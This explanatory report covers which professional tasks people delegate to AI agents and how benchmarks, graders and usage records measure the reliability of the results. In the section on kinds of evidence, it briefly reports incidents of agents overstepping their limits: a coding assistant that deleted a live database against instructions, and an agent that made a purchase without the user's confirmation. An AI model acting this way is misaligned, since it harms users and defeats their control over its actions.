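# AI Agents in Professional Work: Which Tasks Are Delegated and How Reliable the Results Are

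## What does it mean to delegate work to an AI agent, and how is its reliability measured?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, reading files and creating or changing documents or code. Most current agents run on a large language model, as do chatbots such as ChatGPT. Delegation means giving an agent a task and getting back a finished product, rather than asking it for advice. That product, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a code change, is called the deliverable.

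Researchers do not agree on what "agent" means. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that some use the word for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, while others require tool use, planning or some control over the order of the steps. The stricter usage suits professional work, where the purpose is to produce a deliverable.

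### One assignment, from instruction to memo

A change-of-control provision gives one party to a contract some right, often to terminate, when the other party changes owner. Before an acquisition, someone has to find all of these provisions. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes an assignment of this kind, which the legal-software company Harvey wrote to test agents. A buyer wants to acquire the fictional Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million, and a law-firm partner wants a memo for the deal team and the board. The agent gets a short instruction and a folder containing eight material contracts and other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, that may or may not matter.

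A chatbot given only the instruction could explain what these provisions are and suggest an outline, but the lawyer would still have to read the contracts. An agent works in a loop, which the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. On the Crestview assignment, the model might begin with a command to list the files. The harness, a program that surrounds the model, runs the command and returns the list. The model then requests the contracts one at a time and receives their text. The agent finds that one licence changes from exclusive to non-exclusive when ownership changes, and notes this for the memo with a severity rating. Two agreements define "control" differently, so the agent returns to files it has already opened. It then adds up the financial exposure, writes the memo to a file and stops,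 all without human intervention.

In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an outside run of Harvey's test, agents had only six tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for running commands. Reading files and running commands made up 93 percent of their tool calls.

Chatbots can also use external tools, so products do not divide cleanly into chatbots and agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that, over a week in June 2026, 60.3 percent of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent, called at least one external tool, compared with 21.9 percent of turns in ChatGPT. Tool use alone does not determine how independently a system works. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) attributes that to configuration, which can make a system seek a person's input at most steps or complete many steps from a single prompt.

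Johnston and colleagues distinguish between consultation and production, which is useful for assessing reliability. A lawyer who consults a chatbot still does the work herself, so she has a chance to notice bad advice as she works. When an AI agent produces the finished document, she has to search it for mistakes.

### Tasks, assignments and jobs

Finding the termination clause in one contract is a task. The Crestview memo is an assignment, which combines many tasks with the work of making their results agree. An associate's job includes many assignments and also much that nobody instructs them to do, such as asking the client which contract matters most or noticing that the deal has changed.

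An agent can do well on individual tasks and still deliver a poor assignment overall. Grupen and colleagues call a memo that identifies eight of ten risks "materially incomplete", because either missing risk could change the economics of the deal. Parts that are each correct can also be inconsistent with one another. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 11 professional projects from real materials and made agents build on their own earlier files while new information arrived. All seven systems they tested scored lower on the final package than on the intermediate work, by 11.3 to 18.5 points out of 100. In one project, the client corrected a payment from about 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million, but the agent recorded the new figure only in its change note and left the old one in the schedule that fed the calculation. Some of the drop in scores occurs because the final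 grading adds checks that a client would also make, on whether the files agree and whether the recipient could act on them.

The step from completing an assignment to doing a whole job is larger, and researchers have measured it less. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three benchmarks (standard sets of test assignments), including OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. They concluded that even very high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions, because each test supplies a self-contained brief and accepts a single set of outputs. Part of a professional's job is to work out what the brief should be. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, omitting details such as where to find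 the data in the files.

### Ten memos and seven scores

Published reliability figures use different measures, and the choice of measure can matter more than the choice of agent. Suppose an agent writes ten contract-review memos, each for a different deal. A senior lawyer has drawn up 20 requirements for each memo. A human associate has also written a memo for each deal, so that judges can compare the two without knowing which is which. The agent then repeats every assignment three more times, making four attempts at each.

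| Measure | Definition | Result in the example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion pass rate | Average share of the individual requirements that a deliverable meets | The ten memos meet 190 of 200 requirements | 95% |
| Win rate, counting ties | Share of blind comparisons in which judges prefer the agent's deliverable or call it equal | 5 wins and 2 ties | 70% |
| Win rate, not counting ties | The same, wins only | 5 wins | 50% |
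| Automation rate | Share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the paid professional's and a reasonable client would accept it | 4 memos | 40% |
| All-pass rate, first attempt | Share of assignments in which the deliverable meets every requirement | 3 memos meet all 20 | 30% |
| All-pass on at least one of four attempts | Share of assignments with one or more flawless attempts | 6 assignments | 60% |
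| All-pass on every one of four attempts | Share of assignments with no flawed attempt | 1 assignment | 10% |

The first five rows describe the same ten documents. Seven memos miss something, but most of them miss only one requirement in 20, so the criterion pass rate is high even though the all-pass rate is low. The gap between the two rates is just as wide in real results. The top system in Vals AI's November 2026 run met 96.3 percent of the criteria but fully completed only 27.1 percent of the assignments. The Crestview assignment has 57 criteria. An agent that met each one 96.3 percent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 57 only about 12 percent of the time.

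A win rate can depend heavily on whether ties are counted. Brand and Burnham report that one version of GPT-5.2 scored 50 percent on GDPval when only wins are counted and 71 percent when ties are included.

The automation rate comes from the Remote Labor Index. In the invented example, it is lower than the win rate because three memos read better than the associate's but each skips a contract that the brief covered, so a client would send them back. A checklist can have the opposite problem, passing work that covers every item but is poorly done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried detailed grading lists for each project but gave them up because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, above all in design. Their evaluators judge the deliverable as a whole.

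The table includes the last two rows because an agent given the same instruction can produce a different result each time. Suppose an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at an assignment. The usual estimate of its chance of succeeding in all of k attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in four attempts and k = 2, that gives 3/6, or 50 percent. Researchers then average this estimate over all the assignments.

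Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business workflows, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 percent of single attempts and got 47.5 percent of the workflows right all 20 times. For Kimi K3 the figures were 57.4 and 17.6 percent, so the gap between the two models grew from nine points to thirty when every attempt had to succeed. If each of Claude's attempts had the same independent 66.5 percent chance of success, it would get almost no workflow right all 20 times. Its failures must therefore cluster in particular workflows, which a user could learn not to delegate. Failures are harder to manage when they move between tasks from one attempt to the next, as in one set-up of *Bank-World* (2026), where a Gemini model attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. It completed 19 of them at least once but none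 all eight times.

The right measure of reliability depends on the work. The single-attempt success rate suits a firm that wants one memo, but a firm that runs the same process every week needs to know how often the agent succeeds on every attempt. The rate of success on at least one attempt is useful only if somebody can tell the good attempt from the others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only the single-attempt rate, too often from a single run.

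### Who does the judging

Automatic tests cost the least and give the most consistent results. Li and colleagues' tests inspect the company's records after the agent finishes, to check that the right booking changed and nothing else did. They caught many runs that had ended normally but left the records wrong. However, tests can only check what someone can state as a rule, and a memo with correct sums and real sources can still give bad advice. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses tests for arithmetic, consistency between fields and file structure. It compares factual claims with the web pages that the agent cites, and uses a grader for questions such as whether a recommendation weighs the user's trade-offs.

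Experts can grade an agent's work, but they are slow and often disagree. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style. Mazeika and colleagues report much higher agreement, 94.4 percent, among evaluators who spent an average of 11.4 minutes on projects that had taken freelancers 28.9 hours. Easy cases probably explain part of the higher agreement, because the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5 percent of projects, and evaluators can easily agree that a corrupt file is a failure. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the deliverables become more complex.

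AI graders, usually language models that apply an expert's list of requirements, now do much of the scoring. OpenAI's grader agreed with the GDPval experts 66 percent of the time, only five points below the experts' agreement with each other. But AI graders tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), when a specialised grading model called Jev was confidently wrong, language models from three companies repeated its verdict 96 percent of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50 percent. A second AI grader is therefore a weak check on the first. A high mark on a grading list also doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), the average score from four graders had a correlation of only 0.36 with how often the final result passed an automatic check.

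Clients have the most at stake, and their impressions are easy to sway. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with a language model after reading a description that oversold it, undersold it or described it accurately. How people's opinions of the model changed with use depended on whether it met their expectations and on how confident they felt, but the quality of their work did not predict the change. One of the tasks was inventing funny acronyms, so the result may not extend to a company that pays for due diligence. Still, clients who commission work because they cannot do it themselves are poorly placed to judge its quality.

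Courts have the most authority but see the narrowest range of work. A judge rules on the filings that reach the court, and learns of an invented citation only if someone looks it up. Courts don't rule on a faulty memo unless it leads to a dispute.

### Baselines and the cost of error

A human baseline is how well professionals do on the same task, measured in the same way. Without one, an agent's score is hard to interpret. An all-pass rate of 30 percent is respectable if human associates would manage 25 percent on the same 20 requirements, but it is a reason to stop delegating the task if they would manage 90 percent. Win rates and automation rates include a human baseline because every comparison includes a professional's work. Checklist scores include one only if someone also grades professionals against the checklist.

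The cost of an error matters as much as its frequency. Suppose one agent makes a formatting error in 20 of 100 memos, each costing $100 to fix, and another misses a termination right in one of 100, costing $500,000. The second agent makes errors far less often but does 250 times the damage. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They leave risk out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and is catastrophic in the remaining 1 percent.

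GDPval is one of the few studies to measure how serious a model's failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a professional and asked other experts to rate the model's work. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3 percent that were catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud. In 23 percent of cases, the new experts preferred the model's work. Most of the losses were therefore minor, but a few could have caused serious harm. The paper's estimates of money saved don't account for the cost of catastrophic mistakes or for possible flaws in the professional's work.

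### What each kind of evidence can show

Usage records show which tasks people delegate. Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers to label Codex requests by type and, for a sample, to estimate how long an experienced person would need to do the work. This method covers real use on a larger scale than any survey. However, the labels don't show whether the results were good, and a user who delegated a task estimated at eight hours may have discarded the output.

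Benchmarks measure quality on a chosen set of tasks, and the choice can raise or lower scores. Brand and Burnham report that the developers of APEX-Agents refined its banking, consulting and legal tasks to make them harder for models, which lowers scores relative to ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require dealing with a client or working in a team, which may well raise scores.

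Experiments can establish causes. Morabito and colleagues could attribute differences in opinion to the description because they assigned descriptions at random. The drawback is that their groups were small, with nine people for each of the 18 combinations of model and description.

Recorded failures show what can go wrong and often explain how it happened. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody counts the times such failures didn't occur. Court decisions about invented citations have the same limitation. A rising number could mean more errors, more use of AI, or more frequent checks by judges.

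## Which professional tasks are people handing to agents?

Most of the work people are known to hand to AI agents is software work. Documents, data analysis and office tasks make up a smaller but growing share, and many people outside software jobs use agents to write or run programs. The most detailed evidence comes from two companies that sell agents, OpenAI (Codex) and Anthropic (Claude Code).

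Delegation is harder to count than use. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) separates four layers: what AI can do, what somebody has made available, what workers use, and what they commit to AI. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to explain an indemnity clause is using AI, while one who has set up an agent to review every supplier contract has committed that task to it. Surveys mostly measure use. Usage records come closer to measuring what workers commit to AI, because they include the request, and its wording usually shows whether the person wanted advice or a finished product.

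### Three groups of Codex users

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a tool for programmers. Johnston and colleagues compared three groups of users: individuals on personal plans, staff of organisations on business plans, and OpenAI's own employees. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but the groups differed widely in how far they had moved from ChatGPT to Codex.

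| Group | Used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens | Ran two or more agents at once | Used a "skill" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% | 36.1% | 25.7% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% | 89.3% | 96.2% |

The figures run to 11 June 2026. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The second column gives Codex's share of the tokens each group generated across Codex and ChatGPT. A skill is a set of saved instructions for a recurring task, such as a team's monthly report. The last two columns cover only people who used Codex that week.

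Codex generated 63.3 percent of organisational users' output tokens, although only about one in six of those users had used it. This doesn't mean that organisations delegate 63.3 percent of the work they do with AI, because an agent that works for an hour writes far more text than a chatbot that answers a question.

Use is also uneven between firms. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (August 2026), the top tenth of its enterprise customers generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as a typical customer in June, up from 2.6 times in January. A gap is inevitable because OpenAI ranks the firms by tokens per user, but its growth is informative.

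OpenAI's staff work under unusual conditions, with no usage limits, good knowledge of the models and training from colleagues. Even so, staff outside engineering adopted Codex late. In January 2026, legal and recruiting staff generated almost none of their tokens with it. Departments like these reached about 20 percent by early April and 75 percent within another month, while the company was running training sessions. Johnston and colleagues conclude that model quality alone cannot explain adoption, because all three groups had access to similar models and used them differently. They point to access to files, management expectations and arrangements for review. The kind of work probably matters too, since OpenAI is a software company and most of its customers are not.

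### Mostly software, and not only by programmers

Johnston and colleagues used an AI model to sort Codex requests by the result the user wanted. Outside OpenAI, they sampled 4 percent of users. In all three groups, the most common categories were parts of software production: running and releasing systems, writing code, understanding existing code, managing applications and testing. OpenAI's staff also delegated a lot of research and business administration. In other organisations, people in sales, marketing and recruiting often used Codex to make documents, presentations and spreadsheets.

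In a sample of more than 10 million messages from OpenAI's enterprise customers, coding and running systems or agents accounted for nearly 75 percent of messages to agents, according to the company's August report. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT.

Claude Code usage looks similar. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. About 56 percent of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. Another 17 percent went to operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it, and 14 percent to planning a change or working out how an existing system behaves. The remaining 13 percent produced data analysis or prose.

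That mix changed in seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent. Data analysis and writing documents together rose from about 10 to 20 percent of sessions. Better models may have left fewer bugs to fix, but new users with other kinds of work would also have lowered the share spent fixing code. Since total use was growing, people may have fixed as much code as before.

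*How are AI agents used?*, an independent count by Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, also found a concentration in software. It examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents to use, and software tools made up 67 percent of the total and 90 percent of downloads. The count probably overstates the share of software work, because it relies on sites where programmers share code and does not show whether anyone used a tool after downloading it. Stein also found that tools that change something, such as a file or an account, grew from 27 to 65 percent of use between November 2024 and February 2026, while the share of tools that only read or analyse fell.

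Software came first partly because these products began as programmers' tools. Code also suits delegation because it is already digital, it divides into small parts, and tests can catch many mistakes. OpenAI attributes slower progress in other office work to tasks that are hard to specify and lack clear criteria for a correct result.

People outside software jobs also delegate software work to agents. In the Claude Code study, a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses across a folder of contracts counts as a legal user, even if the session is mostly programming. Among OpenAI's enterprise customers, coding accounted for almost 60 percent of the messages that designers sent to agents, and recruiters devoted 32 percent of theirs to operating systems and agents. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) puts engineering and coding at over a quarter of the Codex work of OpenAI's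 own business staff. So when more lawyers use agents, some are delegating contract reviews and others are building tools they would once have asked a programmer for or gone without.

### Reports, emails and explanations

Records from general-purpose products give a better view of non-coding work. For its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic classified the main output of conversations in Claude's chat product and in Cowork, its agent for office work. The classifier identified an output in 93 percent of them. Explanations were the most common, at 17 percent, followed by documents and reports at 15 percent and guidance at 11 percent. Written products, such as documents and presentations, and conversational outputs, such as explanations, each made up about a third of conversations. Code and technical work made up about a sixth.

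Many of these conversations were personal. Among those for work, documents and reports were the most common (20 percent), ahead of explanations (9 percent), email drafts (7 percent) and analyses or summaries (6 percent). Only some of this is delegation, because an explanation is advice, and the user may have supplied most of a report's argument during a long exchange.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range of work in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. The researchers classified about 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, sent six months after each organisation adopted the product. Workers most often used it for writing, communication and summarising information, and they also used it for research, planning, data analysis, legal and regulatory questions, and finance. According to the technology news site TechInformed's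 report on the paper, more than half of active users did some documentation or technical writing in a given week.

These figures mostly cover consultation. Chatterji and colleagues' data end in March 2026, and ChatGPT, not Codex, produced the overwhelming majority of the tokens in that period. By June, however, Codex accounted for 64 percent of tokens among OpenAI's enterprise customers. The tasks in the paper therefore show where professionals find AI useful, and perhaps where they will delegate next, but not what they were already delegating.

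### How 108-fold growth can leave few users

OpenAI reports that between February and the August report, weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal roles, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. From August 2025 to early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations.

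Such multiples depend heavily on the starting number of users. Suppose a group of companies had 10 lawyers and 10,000 engineers using Codex in February. Growth of 108-fold would bring the lawyers to 1,080, an increase of 1,070, while fivefold growth would bring the engineers to 50,000, an increase of 40,000. At OpenAI itself, the number of non-developers using Codex grew only 12-fold, because far more of them had used it from the start.

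Absolute levels of use are more modest. Johnston and colleagues labelled users by the kind of request they made most often, and only 0.6 percent of organisational Codex users fell under legal and policy work, compared with 18 percent under full-stack engineering alone. Codex produced 1.9 percent of output tokens for the average organisational user in a legal job, but 17.6 percent for all such users combined.

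The two legal figures are compatible because a few people use Codex very heavily. In a group of 100 lawyers, for example, 98 might use only ChatGPT, while the other two generate 95 percent of their tokens with Codex and produce 11 times as much text as each of their colleagues. Codex would then account for an average of 1.9 percent of each lawyer's tokens but about 17 percent of the group's total, very close to the published figures. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but a legal department that appears to be using agents may well have only a few lawyers who do.

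Non-developers together make up a sizeable minority of Codex users. The Next Web put them at roughly 20 percent of the five million weekly users, or about a million people. The share is higher in Johnston and colleagues' paper, where the published non-developer categories add up to about 30 percent of organisational users and nearly 40 percent of individuals, including those whose use is mainly personal. The two sources may define a developer differently or count over different periods. Either way, developers were still the majority in June 2026.

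### Larger requests

People have also begun to ask for more at once, according to Johnston and colleagues, who used a small language model, GPT-5 mini, to estimate how long requests would take a person. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. Over the same period, the share who made at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent. The first message in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour of work, which suggests that people hand over the broad job first and then send corrections.

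Part of the rise could come from people using agents more often. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who sends two requests a month has a 2 percent chance of sending at least one large request, and someone who sends 30 has a 26 percent chance. The published figures count users rather than requests, so they can't be used to tell how much of the rise comes from more frequent use and how much from a shift toward larger requests.

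The time estimates are rough as well. To check them, Johnston and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and compared its estimates with the average time of the five fastest people. The correlation was 0.65, which is good evidence that the model can distinguish short coding problems from long ones, but weaker evidence that it can recognise a day's work on a contract or a forecast. OpenAI calls the estimates "directional rather than exact". The sample was also limited to 0.1 percent of individual users, drawn only from those who let OpenAI train on their data. It included no organisational accounts, so it provides little evidence about the size of the assignments that firms delegate.

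### How much people leave to the agent

Anthropic has tracked how people divide work with its Claude models since early 2025. Its classifier labels a conversation automated if the user gives Claude a task and adds little further input, or returns only with corrections. It labels a conversation "augmented", or collaborative, if the user refines the work with Claude, asks for feedback or tries to learn something.

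In chat, collaborative and automated use have stayed close. Collaborative use led by 56 to 41 percent in January 2025, but automated use had overtaken it by August. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) found collaboration ahead again in November 2025, by 52 to 45 percent. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to stay involved. Between the August and November samples, it also changed the model that does the labelling, though it says such changes usually have modest effects. Collaboration rose slightly again in February 2026, according to *Learning curves* (Anthropic, March 2026). Chat users therefore did not move steadily towards handing over whole tasks during this period.

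In November 2025, about three-quarters of the traffic on Claude's programming interface, through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude, was automated. Businesses used the interface for routine work such as sorting emails, processing invoices and writing sales messages. By February 2026, sales outreach, which includes researching potential customers, and the monitoring of financial markets had each at least doubled their share.

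Yet Anthropic also reports that the automated share of its API traffic fell sharply between November and February, even as coding moved from chat to the API. The fall is hard to interpret because Anthropic can analyse only one API request and its reply at a time, so each record contains little of any longer exchange. Claude Code, a growing part of the traffic, splits one job into many small requests, and each gets its own label. The automated share could therefore change because software packages its requests differently, even if people delegate the same tasks.

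A task can also be fully automated without the person giving up much judgement. "Translate this paragraph into French", for example, leaves little to decide. Anthropic's June report therefore examined autonomy, which a classifier rates from 1 to 5 according to how much the model decides for itself. Calculations and translations scored low, while apps, websites and presentations, where the model has to choose among many acceptable results, scored high.

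Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, and by 0.37 points on average. About two-thirds of that gap arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task, and the rest because they asked for different things. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. More capable models explain only part of the gap, which was still 0.26 points when Anthropic compared conversations that used the same Sonnet model. People who choose Claude Code may be more willing to delegate, so the comparison doesn't prove that the product changes their behaviour.

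The study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by about ten actions from the agent. The agent took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80 percent of the execution decisions.

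This division resembles the one between a manager and an assistant, but it can be misleading in professional work. An agent preparing a valuation might choose between two revenue figures in the source files, which could look like a detail of execution but change the recommendation. Counting decisions gives that choice the same weight as choosing a file name.

The sample also leaves out the most automated uses. Anthropic excluded sessions that run from a single command without further conversation, as well as Claude Code embedded in other companies' tools and automated pipelines. It says these uses make up a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in them, so the 70 percent figure applies to people who work with the agent interactively.

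### What workers and firms report

Independent surveys include people whom the companies' records miss, such as those who do not use AI. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 58 percent of employees said they deliberately used AI at work. TechInformed reports that in a nationally representative survey of US firms, nearly 60 percent of those using AI used it in only one to three business functions. AI use is thus common among workers but narrow in many firms, whereas OpenAI's records of paying enterprise customers suggest a much broader spread. Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable and spent more on research than those without it, which would explain some of the difference.

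Surveys and usage records also both show that document work is a major use of AI. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of government workers in several countries, found high use of generative AI in every profession for reading, writing and editing reports and correspondence. Staff in social welfare and housing used it little overall but often relied on it for meeting minutes.

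Senior staff may be more likely than junior staff to use AI but send fewer messages when they do. In the public-sector survey, 77 percent of supervisors used generative AI, compared with 62 percent of other staff. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives. The survey counts everyone who uses AI, while OpenAI counts messages per active user, so a manager who sends two requests a week raises the share of supervisors using AI but lowers the average number of messages from senior staff. The two sources also cover different workforces.

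Most surveys can't distinguish delegation from other uses of AI. The European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, which *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) analyses, asked workers a yes-or-no question about whether they used AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations. Someone who looked up a synonym and someone who delegated a market study would both have said yes. Stein notes that user surveys often fail to distinguish chatbots from agents, so independent evidence on agents remains limited. The independent evidence supports the companies' claim that AI use is widespread, but not their figures for how much work people delegate.

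### What the companies' records leave out

The companies that publish these records profit when customers delegate more. In August 2026 OpenAI presented the gap between heavy and typical users as a reason for firms to extend agents beyond engineering. Two academics, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, worked on both the Codex study and the ChatGPT Enterprise paper as paid contractors for OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, argues that this casts doubt on the independence that academic authors would normally bring. Both papers disclose the arrangement and report findings unfavorable to the product, such as the 1.9 percent for legal users. Outsiders' lack of access to the underlying messages is a bigger problem, because they have to rely on what the companies choose to count.

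AI models also label nearly everything in these records. The labels are easier to trust when other evidence can confirm them. When Anthropic's classifier labelled a session as having created or changed code, automatic logs confirmed a change in more than 90 percent of cases. Johnston and colleagues compared their user-type labels with the job titles of a small sample of employees and found over 90 percent agreement for engineers and for sales staff. No such records exist for checking judgements about autonomy or about who made a decision. Anthropic also makes the agent that its classifier assesses, so the two may share blind spots.

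Token counts measure activity rather than value. An agent that tries five wrong approaches before finding the right one produces more tokens than an agent that succeeds on its first try. OpenAI acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little. Forlini pointed to a table in the enterprise paper that compares firms' ChatGPT use with their revenue per employee before they adopted it. After controlling for other factors, the researchers found no meaningful association between that revenue and tokens per employee or messages per user. This suggests that heavy users weren't especially productive firms to begin with, but it doesn't show whether AI later made them more productive.

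Anthropic's strictest measure of success requires firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, saved code or explicit approval from the user. People who know the subject of a task succeed more often by that measure, but Anthropic cannot see what happens to the code after the session. The evidence is weaker outside software, because a user who thanks the agent for a memo may not have checked its citations.

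## How often can agents complete a whole professional assignment?

The best agents now succeed most of the time on short office assignments with clear instructions, but clients would still reject about five in six of their deliverables on freelance projects such as product models, animations and floor plans. The evidence comes mainly from three benchmarks that span several occupations: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. Because they use different assignments and define success differently, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on one and 2.5 percent on another.

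### GDPval: a day's work from 44 occupations

For OpenAI's GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues selected 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60 percent of tasks were digital. The occupations range from lawyers and nurses to audio technicians. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks from their own work, and each task received about five human reviews.

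The average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task Brand and Burnham describe, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The agent gets a spreadsheet of prices but has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web.

For the main results, each model attempted 220 of the tasks three times. Three experts compared each deliverable with a professional's without being told which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, with experts rating its work better than or equal to the professional's 47.6 percent of the time. The win rates of OpenAI's own models rose quickly, from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o to 39 percent for GPT-5. These rates exclude ties, and the paper uses them to estimate savings in time and cost. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and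 wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model had a low win rate.

File format made a large difference. GPT-5 was the best at following instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had formatting errors that Patwardhan and colleagues called egregious. When they told the model to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting, the black squares disappeared, the share of bad PowerPoint files fell to 64 percent, and the win rate rose by five points. Claude did better than GPT-5 on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text. The occupations that need slides differ from those that need only text, so subject matter may account for some of this pattern.

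Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with experts preferring its work to the professional's in 60 percent of comparisons and rating the two equal in 14 percent. About 5 percent of the tasks have become easier because they assume a date that has now passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. One such task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

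Other companies have since run newer models on the same tasks, but they score the models against one another instead. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, AI graders compare two models' deliverables at a time, and the results determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three are practically tied, since a nine-point lead implies winning about 51 percent of comparisons. Opus 5.5 should win about 82 percent of comparisons with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis fixes at 1600 points as the reference.

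These ratings can't be converted into win rates against professionals. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an earlier version anchored the scale to professionals' work, but the current one anchors it to the DeepSeek model. The current ratings can therefore show which of two agents is better, but not whether either is good enough.

Mercor, a company that sells expert-written tests and training data to AI developers, also publishes GDPval scores. Its *APEX Benchmarks* lists Opus 5.5 at 88.3 percent. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that this is an average mark from an AI grader, so it does not mean that Opus 5.5 would match or beat a professional 88 percent of the time. When Mercor extends the benchmark with 132 new tasks, the model's score drops to 75.8 percent. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models on the public ones, which have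 been available since 2025.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index are jobs that a client paid a freelancer to do. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, with the original briefs and input files. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 after several rounds of review. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some large ones raise the averages to about 29 hours and $633.

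The researchers excluded physical work, projects that involve dealing with the client, and anything that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end software. As a result, the collection leans heavily towards design, video, audio, architecture and 3D modelling, and omits some of the programming that agents do best. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so even an agent with a perfect score would be untested on much of the freelance market.

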